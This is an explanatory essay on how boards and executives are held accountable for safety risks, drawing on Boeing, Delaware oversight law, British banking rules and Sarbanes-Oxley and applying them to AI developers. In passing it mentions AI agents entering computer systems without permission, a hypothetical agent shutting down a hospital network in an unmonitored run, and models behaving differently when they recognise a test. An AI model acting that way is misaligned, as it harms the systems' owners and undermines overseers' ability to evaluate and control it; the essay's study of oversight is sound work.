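Boeing's directors created the Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders later sued over how the board had overseen safety before the committee existed. The committee's first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines, and its responsibilities covered the design, manufacture and maintenance of Boeing's aircraft. Boeing also created a safety organisation among its staff, partly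 so that the directors would hear about problems sooner.

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died, but somebody easily could have. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, but nobody made the required record, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

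On paper, the committee had much of what a safety committee needs. It had been running for more than four years, its remit included manufacturing, and its chair had spent his career around dangerous machines. The accident shows that a committee like this can exist for years while basic factory controls do not work. It does not prove that the committee was useless, since the committee may have prevented other accidents. A single failure is also weaker evidence than a study of 70 banks.

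Part of the explanation is probably that directors receive only what the company records. If nobody records that a worker has opened a door plug, a director could read every page of the reports without finding out. OpenAI's directors had the same problem in 2026, because even a perfect report to the committee would have left out whatever happened in runs the company was not monitoring.

An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the Federal Aviation Administration reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of the company's safety culture. Managers could describe the new safety system, but many of the people who were supposed to use it found it confusing. The panel learned this by talking to staff at several Boeing sites, which a board committee could have done without waiting for a report.

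## What does the law require of boards?

Boeing's shareholders have sued its directors twice over safety, and the results show how little US law requires of a board. In 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn let the first suit proceed because the shareholders alleged that the directors had no system for receiving reports on aircraft safety before two Boeing planes crashed. In August 2026 Zurn dismissed the second suit, over the door plug that blew out near Portland. By then Boeing's board had a safety committee, which had received many reports.

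Both suits relied on the duty of oversight, which under Delaware law requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to heed its warnings. Directors are subject to the corporate law of the state where their company is incorporated, wherever it does business. Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and Google's parent Alphabet are all incorporated in Delaware.

### How the duty developed

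Directors' duty to oversee their company comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid doctors for referring patients and lost about $250 million in penalties and repayments. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted its reasoning ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. According to a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, directors can be held liable under these cases if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they had one but consciously failed to monitor it or ignored its warnings.

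For two decades these suits almost never succeeded. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them somewhat easier to bring when they concern a company's most important safety risk. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received several warnings about the factories, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company pointed out that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers spoke to the board about operations in general. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough. It reasoned that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

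Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors treated the first 737 MAX crash mainly as a legal and public relations problem. She found that the shareholders had a plausible case on both grounds. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

The McDonald's ruling of January 2023 extended the duty to officers. Shareholders accused the head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. At an AI company, this would presumably apply to a head of safety who learned that a model was dangerous and kept it from the chief executive and the board. The judge later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded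 to the problem, even if not very well.

### Why most suits fail

Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were neglecting their duty. Even severe carelessness is not enough. Because the shareholders are suing on the company's behalf, they usually also have to explain in detail why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. They must do this before they can question anyone under oath, using whatever minutes and board papers they have persuaded the company or a court to release.

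The 2026 Boeing ruling shows how hard it is to win a claim that a board failed in its oversight. The shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags, including reports of inexperienced workers and weak quality checks. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, their complaint devoted 95 pages to routine board and committee reports from a three-year period. Those pages helped the directors because they showed that the board was regularly informed about safety. The warnings also had to be so clear that ignoring them implied "a conscious disregard of duty". Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* reports that the judge, Zurn, wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized".

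The shareholders had also alleged that the board approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully, according to an article by Boeing's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This was a more serious allegation than failing to read reports, but Zurn still dismissed the whole case and barred the shareholders from bringing it again.

A few suits get further. In January 2026 a Delaware judge let one go ahead against a company's directors and chief executive over sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors over users' privacy reached trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day. Directors of Blue Bell testified at another trial, which ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial*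 (2026) called a win for them "highly probable", even though their testimony about how they monitored warnings had surprised the court.

This leniency has a reasonable defence, since accidents look predictable afterwards and few competent people would join a board if they could lose their savings over an honest mistake. But it also means directors can oversee safety badly for years without breaking the law.

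### A Risk Report that nobody discussed

In March, the directors of a hypothetical AI developer in Delaware receive a 180-page Risk Report by email. On page 112, the Risk Report states that the company does not monitor a third of its training runs. The board meets in April, June and September, and the minutes contain no mention of the report. In October, an agent in one of the unmonitored runs shuts down a hospital network. The company loses $2 billion in settlements and cancelled contracts, and its shareholders sue the directors.

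Under the first ground, the shareholders would argue that the board had no working system for overseeing its most important risk. The directors would point to the report, which reached them on schedule. But *Marchand* requires the board itself to make an effort to monitor the risk, and the board went three meetings without mentioning the report, which suggests that it made no such effort.

On the second ground, the shareholders need to show that the directors knew about the unmonitored runs and consciously did nothing. A director who never opened the report could truthfully say that she did not know. Her admission would strengthen the argument that the board had no real system, but it would help her against the charge that she ignored a warning.

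Other facts could decide the case either way:

| Additional fact | Whom it helps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No board committee was responsible for safety | Shareholders | Blue Bell and Boeing had the same gap |
| The email carrying the report quoted the sentence about unmonitored runs | Shareholders | Directors could hardly deny having seen it |
| The head of safety asked to speak at the June meeting and the chair refused | Shareholders | It looks like a decision not to hear a warning |
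| A board committee discussed the report for an hour | Directors | A board can delegate this work |
| Managers told the board in June that monitoring would be complete by December | Directors | They could believe that somebody was fixing the problem |
| The report rated the overall risk as "low" | Directors | It gave them less reason to think they had to act |

Without any of these facts, the shareholders would have a better case than most, and a judge might well let it go to trial. If the committee had still held its hour of discussion, they would probably lose. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee risks from AI.

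### Minutes and understanding

Suppose that in June the directors spend ten minutes on the report. None has read past the introduction, and none asks about monitoring. The company's lawyer records that the board "received, reviewed and discussed" it. The directors are now in a much better legal position, although they know no more than before.

A more diligent director could be worse off legally. If she calls the head of evaluations and learns that some runs were unmonitored, she can no longer say she didn't know. She has to act on what she learned, and should make sure the minutes record that she did. Companies can respond by keeping warnings out of writing, which leaves less evidence of what directors knew but also makes directors less likely to learn of problems.

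The duty therefore mainly encourages boards to receive the analysis, which is the first step of engagement. It gives companies a strong reason to create a committee, put safety on its agenda and send it regular reports, but gives directors much less reason to understand those reports. Judges have no good way to test what a director understood two years earlier, so they look at the records. This is still an improvement on a board like Blue Bell's, because directors who never discuss safety are very unlikely to understand it.

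A court could learn more from minutes that included directors' questions and managers' answers. "Ms Lee asked why the company did not monitor these runs, and the head of safety said it lacked the computing power" is much better evidence than "a discussion followed". Lawyers often prefer the shorter version, because a detailed record can also help the other side.

### What public benefit status adds

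The duty of oversight protects the company and its shareholders. If a model kills people, a court hearing an oversight suit will consider what the deaths cost the company. Directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, have a wider duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, explains that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

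In practice, the duty to consider the public protects cautious directors more than it punishes reckless ones. A board that gives up revenue to delay a dangerous model can say the law required it to consider the public. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. But a board that releases the model can say it balanced the interests and came to a different conclusion. Delaware law protects that decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

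The word "informed" could give directors some reason to read a Risk Report. However, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, not the members of the public at risk. In a listed company, shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports for Anthropic, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million option would let shareholders with much smaller holdings sue.

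Outside shareholders who want to enforce the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust face a much higher barrier. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that they must hold at least 10% of the votes attached to a defined group of shares for a year, and keep them throughout the lawsuit. If those shares make up half of a $1.5 trillion company, 10% of them would cost $75 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but an outside shareholder's complaint would most likely be about one of them.

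### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI's directors have a more specific legal obligation under the memorandum that the company signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On this account, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, understated its power when he said that it could "request" delays.

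This is a better tool than a shareholder suit because the committee can use it before anybody gets hurt. A state official also has an interest in seeing that OpenAI keeps the agreement, and doesn't need to own shares. But the power to halt a release doesn't oblige the committee's members to read the analysis first, or to halt anything. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little.

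### Companies outside Delaware

Elon Musk moved the legal home of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion, which only a few of the largest investors could own. Texas law also presumes that directors acted properly unless shareholders can point to something like fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

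So a suit like the first one against Boeing would be harder to bring against xAI's parent company than against Anthropic. Other states are also trying to draw companies away from Delaware by arguing that it is too hard on directors, which gives Delaware's courts a reason not to make the duty stricter. The Delaware cases do not bind developers in France, China or the United Arab Emirates, which are governed by their own countries' company law.

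### AI laws and codes

AI laws and codes deal more directly with risk analysis, but they mostly regulate the company rather than its board. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that California, New York and the European Union all want developers to plan for and report on the risks of using models internally. This matters because staff often have access to a model well before the public does. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

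California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively internally, and what internal governance ensures that these reviews happen. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

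But the law does not require directors to see those summaries, so a state office could receive a risk analysis that the board has never discussed. A company could comply by giving its board an important role or by leaving everything to a committee of managers. SB 53 does require companies to pass certain staff warnings to directors, which a later section covers.

SB 53 may have a larger effect when combined with the duty of oversight. In the 2026 Boeing ruling, Zurn distinguished between business risks, which directors may weigh at their discretion, and clear legal obligations, which they must obey. A company that breaks its own safety framework may now be breaking the law, whereas before SB 53 it was mostly breaking a promise. If a framework published under SB 53 requires a test before release, directors who knowingly approve a launch without that test may lose the protection they would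 have for an ordinary business decision. Companies can avoid this risk by writing vague frameworks, and the law gives them some reason to do so.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law and also lets each company decide what role its board plays. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. An outside audit could be more useful to directors than a staff summary because the auditor does not report to the chief executive, but this depends on directors receiving the full audit and meeting the auditor without managers present.

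The European Union's code of practice is the most specific about boards. A developer meets its rules on responsibility if it has a committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, that oversees the risk; named executives who are responsible for managing it; another executive who supports and monitors their work and does not also run research or products; and someone, such as a head of internal audit, who checks that the arrangement works and reports to the supervisory board. This is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends. It would also make it harder for a company to make one executive responsible both for a launch and for challenging it.

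The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The duties it covers come from the EU's AI Act and apply to all five companies. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

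| Rules | What must the board do? | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Receive certain staff warnings; no required discussion or approval of risk analysis | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No required discussion or approval of risk analysis | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Under the code, oversee risk through a committee or another independent body; no required vote on each model | Duties since August 2025, Commission's powers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

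A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a European fine of €1.5 billion. California's maximum fine is too small to worry such a company, although a public finding that it broke a safety law would do more damage than the fine. The company, rather than its directors, pays any of these fines.

### Suits over AI so far

The suits that have reached AI companies' boards concern other subjects. In November 2026 a shareholder accused Alphabet's directors of ignoring red flags about AI, but the complaint is about copyright and the use of people's images and voices in training (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). A Delaware suit accuses the board of Oracle, which builds data centres for AI, of concealing the risks of that construction and overrating the near-term value of the spending (Corso, 2026, *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout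 Risks*).

In November four non-profit groups filed the suit most relevant to the summer's incidents, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. It does not name any directors. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face breach and lists other cases in which agents entered computer systems without permission. The groups want a court order against the companies, so they don't have to prove what any director knew. But the case could bring out internal documents showing what directors knew, much as Elon Musk's suit did for OpenAI's old board, and shareholders might then use them against the directors.

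### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. US securities law makes a company's directors liable to investors for false or misleading statements in its registration statement, unless they investigated reasonably and believed the statements were true. Investors do not have to prove bad faith. Anthropic's directors therefore have a more direct legal reason to read what the company tells investors about risk than to read its Risk Reports.

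The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that an earlier draft devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages (31%) to risks, compared with 38 of 277 (14%) for SpaceX. In the draft, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also admitted that a model's awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety.

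Anthropic's directors could hardly claim later that nobody had told them tests might be misleading, but general warnings of this kind counted for little in the 2026 Boeing case. Disclosure also protects the company, since an investor who read 94 pages about dangers will struggle to argue that Anthropic hid them. Directors can meet the duty to disclose a risk by describing it accurately, even if they do nothing to reduce it.

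Anthropic discloses less about who decides whether to release a model. Sharma reports that, in the filing, the company describes how its Frontier Red Team, a group of staff who test for dangerous abilities, checks each model before release for skills that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case and may delay or restrict a model. The board's safety and risk committee "helps oversee" this process. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions.

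Sharma suggests a test that directors could apply without technical knowledge. Before approving a launch, they would ask the chief financial officer what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, its contracts and its executives' pay. If the delay would cause a crisis, the company is not really in a position to act on a bad safety finding, and the directors should know that before they receive one.

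As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to describe each year its board's role in overseeing risk. For cybersecurity, US rules require it to name any responsible board committee and explain how that committee learns of threats. These rules cover attacks on the company's own systems, but not what its models might do to other people's systems. Extending them to dangerous models would be a small change, and investors would at least learn whether the directors hear about a model before its release.

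OpenAI may be next, having submitted a confidential draft of its own filing in June 2026. Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, expects it to list in 2027. It must publish the filing before it can sell shares, and investors will then be able to compare what OpenAI says about the Safety and Security Committee's power with the text of its agreement with California.

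## Does personal accountability make executives pay attention?

A leader who ignores a risk analysis rarely faces personal consequences. Shareholders' suits against directors seldom succeed, and the AI laws in California, New York and Europe fine the company. Personal accountability is meant to change this by naming one person who must answer for a risk. Unlike a senator or a director, that person can't assume that somebody else has read the report.

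Personal accountability takes four forms. A company or regulator can assign responsibility for a risk to a named person. It can require that person to sign an attestation, which is a statement that something is true or has been done. It can tie part of an executive's pay to safety. The law can impose civil or criminal penalties, such as fines, bans from an industry or prison. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI, and banking has the most.

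### Senior managers at British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It covers top executives and a few outside directors, including the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees.

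Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business they must answer for. The bank also maps who is responsible for what, so a regulator can see whether anybody answers for, say, its outside computer suppliers. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager if it proves they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. "I didn't know" is a poor defence, because a reasonable manager would often have found out. In Delaware, by contrast, a director can be safer from one kind of claim if they never opened a report.

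Two regulators run the regime, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms that answered a survey said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of regulated firms. The small sample, about 120 firms, matters less than the fact that their regulator was asking the questions, since few banks would tell it that its rules were useless. The PRA itself advises caution for this reason.

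It also cites a survey of bank employees by an industry standards body. In 2016, 58% agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and in 2019, 66% did. Employees had less reason to flatter the regulator, but the survey had no comparison group, and the mix of participating firms changed between those years.

The regime may have worked mainly by giving managers a clearer view of their firms. *Has The FCA Made Individual Responsibility In Banking A Reality?* (2022), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, quotes Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, who said in 2020 that people had first seen the regime as "a big enforcement stick". In practice, he said, it had led firms to repair their internal systems so that managers had "much greater line of sight" over the business. Supervisors also began asking banks which manager would fix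 a given problem, and about 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

Regulators have rarely punished senior managers under the SMCR. *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, an article in the trade publication GRIP, identifies the manager as Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. Regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter, conduct that has little to do with neglecting a risk.

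In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. An AI executive who accepts a reassuring summary from the team that wants to launch makes a similar mistake.

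According to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, by May 2026 the regulators had brought no cases under the duty that makes managers answer for rule-breaking in their areas. The PRA punished Abarca under a separate rule of conduct. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request in November 2024, gives outcomes for 30 investigations of senior managers closed since the start of 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. Another 23 investigations were still open. The largest group, seven, concerned honesty, integrity and reputation, and only six were mainly about a manager's failings in the job or a firm's systems and controls.

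A manager is therefore very unlikely to be under investigation. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* puts open investigations at about 0.02% of senior roles, or one in 5,000. The threat could still deter managers if they overestimate the risk or fear even an investigation that ends without a penalty. A practitioner gave GRIP the plausible opinion that a board "nods off" when it hears about fines for companies but pays attention when its own members could be fined or disqualified.

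The less successful half of the regime requires firms to certify every year that staff below the top are fit for their jobs. In the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), several respondents to a consultation, including firms, called the certificate a formality. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish the certificate. According to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), the whole regime covers around 139,000 people and costs firms £434.5 million a year, and the FCA expects its proposals to cut that cost by about 53%.

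Senior managers would keep their duties under the proposals, but some appointments would no longer need a regulator's approval. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists the chairs of board risk and audit committees and the head of internal audit among these appointments. The changes depend on a bill that was still in the House of Commons in late November (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)). After ten years, officials want to keep named responsibility for a few people at the top and drop the yearly certificate for everyone else.

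### What US executives sign about their accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 relies more heavily on signatures. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, whose chief executive later told a jury that he knew little about accounting. The chief executive and finance chief of a US listed company must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can face ten years in prison, or 20 if the violation was wilful.

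No finance chief can personally check every sale in 40 countries, so many companies have lower-level managers certify their own figures first, although the Act doesn't require it. For example, the head of the Brazilian office signs for Brazil's figures, the regional head collects the certificates from each country before signing for South America, and so on up to the chief executive. This is useful when somebody refuses to sign or adds an exception, because the next person up then has to deal with the problem or sign despite knowing about it.

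It is harder to say whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act improved company accounts. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after it passed, but did more to reach profit targets by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An AI company might respond to a certification requirement in a similar way, by reporting its tests accurately but running fewer of the tests that could embarrass it.

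That study compares the years before and after 2002, when auditors also got a new regulator and several famous frauds had caused widespread alarm, so it cannot isolate the effect of the signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) comes closer. It examines a summer 2002 order that required the heads of large companies to swear that recent accounts were accurate. Share prices barely reacted, whether or not a company certified on time. Investors apparently learned little from the signatures, perhaps because they already knew which companies to distrust.

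The word "knowingly" also lets executives argue that they didn't know. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with signing false certificates, among other crimes. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him. His lawyers said the finance chiefs had hidden it from him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him.

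### Aviation's accountable manager

European and British aviation rules require each airline and aircraft maintenance company to name an accountable manager. This person must have the authority to ensure the company can pay for its work and do it to the required standard. At a maintenance company, the accountable manager signs a commitment that staff will follow the company's approved manual at all times. If someone other than the chief executive holds the role, the chief executive must also sign. The people who monitor safety and compliance have direct access to the accountable manager.

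It is useful to give one person both responsibility for safety and control of the money. An inspector who thinks an aircraft needs another week in the hangar can then take the problem to the one person who has the budget for the delay and must answer for refusing it. A head of safety who has to ask somebody else for the money can be formally responsible but have no power to act.

Flying has become very safe, but no study appears to separate the accountable manager's contribution from those of better aircraft, pilot training and accident investigation. The case for the role therefore rests more on its design than on measured results.

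### Bonuses for safety

Tying pay to a risk can keep an executive's attention on it all year, if the risk can be measured. The PRA reports that British banks cut bonuses in response to nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, under pay rules that predate the senior managers regime. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had led to more or larger cuts.

Executives can be rewarded for safety despite a fatal disaster if their bonuses depend on a bad measure. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, most of them its own employees. The next year it told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety and paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. Its formula relied heavily on how often workers got hurt, and minor injuries had become rarer. After an outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses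 to a fund for the victims' families.

No leading AI developer appears to publish a formula that ties its executives' pay to catastrophic risk from its models. OpenAI has proposed to count safety cases in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for them, which may affect their pay. Microsoft went further in a related area in 2024, when it tied part of its top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity after serious breaches of its own systems. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus and got about $5 million instead of nearly $11 million. His total pay that year still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares.

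AI companies would have to be careful about tying bonuses to the number of incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of their 2026 break-ins by searching old records, and a bonus that shrank with each discovery would have given their executives a financial reason not to search. Rewarding how quickly a company reports an incident, or what share of its training runs it monitors, would be safer.

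### Named people and signatures at AI companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest example of assigned responsibility at an AI company, but Anthropic calls the policy that created the role voluntary. No regulator approves the appointment, and none can fine or ban an officer for doing the job badly. The policy also doesn't give the officer control of a budget, which an airline's accountable manager would have. And because the officer and the chief executive approve Risk Reports together, each could later blame the other.

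In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance each year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to assess the harm the model could cause and the risk that the company's safety plan would not be enough. It would also have had to describe how the signatory had checked compliance, including which materials they had reviewed, so an executive who had read only a summary would have had to admit it or lie.

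Lawmakers had already weakened the requirement by removing the perjury charge. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost instead of how risky their use was. SB 53, which he signed a year later, prohibits companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law does not require any executive to sign those statements.

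No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require executives to personally certify that a frontier model is safe. The leaders who signed the White House Accord in September 2026 made a promise about their companies' future conduct, so nobody could check it against the facts that day. Since Anthropic became a listed company in November, its chief executive and finance chief have had to certify its quarterly accounts under threat of prison, but no law makes them sign anything similar about a Risk Report.

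British banking may show what AI companies' executives can expect, because banks' senior managers already answer for the AI systems their firms use. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a study of AI in consumer finance. The review found that when an AI system acts largely on its own, it may be clear who is accountable but hard for that person to show meaningful control or prove that they took reasonable steps. The developers of these systems would have the same difficulty.

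### What could an executive truthfully sign?

In a hypothetical example, a company's head of safety must sign a statement before the company releases a model. Experts have tried 3,000 times to get the model to help them make a biological weapon, and every attempt failed. The head of safety would like to sign a statement that the model will not give anyone such help.

She can't, even though the result is good. If the true success rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be:

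0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The tests can rule out, with reasonable confidence, only success rates above 1 in 1,000. If people outside the company make 50,000 similar attempts in a year, as many as 50 could still succeed. Real attackers may also be better than the testers, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Partly because of this last possibility, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommended standard on misaligned models.

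She can truthfully sign statements about what the company did and found, and about what she believes. Each one needs a check beneath it.

| Draft sentence | Can she sign it? | What has to lie beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model will not help anyone make a biological weapon." | No | No available test could establish this |
| "Experts made 3,000 attempts, and none succeeded." | Yes | Auditors compare the total with the raw logs and have someone regrade a random 200 attempts |
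| "Our filters ran on every route to the model this quarter." | Only after a check | A complete list of routes, with a harmless test message sent down each one every day |
| "I know of no serious objection from staff that this statement omits." | Yes, if she asked | Written replies from each evaluation lead, including those who refused to sign |
| "I have read the full analysis and judge the remaining risk acceptable, for these reasons." | Yes, if she believes it | Her own written reasons, and questions from someone who knows the details |

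The sentence about filters is the one that could have caught a real failure. For 11 months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its outside contractors' chats. An executive there could have signed that sentence in good faith in February 2026 and been wrong. If signing had required sending a test message through every route, someone might well have found the gap before she signed.

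She would need a chain of certificates, because she can't check all this herself. Suppose 12 team leads each sign for their own part, and each has a 98% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is:

0.98¹² ≈ 78%

That leaves a 22% chance that at least one certificate beneath hers is wrong, even though every lead is careful, so auditors need to check some certificates independently. The statement should also expire when the company retrains the model, changes the filters or learns of a new way around them, because a signature from May is weak evidence about a model that engineers altered in July.

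### Would accountability backfire?

A company might name somebody with little power as the accountable person and blame them later. AFME, a lobby group for banks, warned in its response, *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, that more onerous duties for the managers who run the regime could push the job down to a head of compliance or human resources. An AI company's head of safety could similarly be blamed for a launch that the chief executive wanted. Aviation's rule offers a good remedy. The company should name whoever controls the money, and if it names anyone else, the chief executive should sign too. A record of each time the chief executive overruled the head of safety would also make it harder to blame the wrong person.

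Serious accidents usually have several causes, so even when the right executive is blamed, that person's actions may not fully explain what happened. Punishing one executive can also make everyone else feel that the matter is closed. A company should therefore keep its investigation of what went wrong separate from any decision about punishment.

Defensive paperwork is a more certain drawback of personal accountability. British banks have spent ten years producing certificates that many of them consider a formality. A safety team that spends its week collecting signatures has less time to test models. It is therefore sensible to ask very few people to sign, and to have them sign statements of specific facts that somebody else can check.

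Stopping people from keeping bad news off paper is harder. Delaware's duty of oversight already gives companies a reason to do it, and so does a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods, as in Scrushy's case. The British duty to take reasonable steps weakens this incentive because a manager can also be punished for not finding out. Regulators can also punish managers for withholding information. Simmons & Simmons describe a £99,600 fine that the FCA imposed on a bank's chief executive for allegedly failing to tell it about foreign investigations and other action against him. He has taken the decision to a tribunal. An AI regulator could also treat early disclosure of a bad test result as a reason for leniency.

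Some capable people will refuse jobs that carry personal penalties. The PRA found that British firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose references included a critical comment, but that the early nervousness about the regime itself had faded. AI researchers may be harder to keep, because they have many other offers, some from countries without such rules. Limiting the penalties to a few senior people would drive away fewer people. If an experienced head of safety resigned rather than sign an accurate description of the tests, the resignation would give the board important information.

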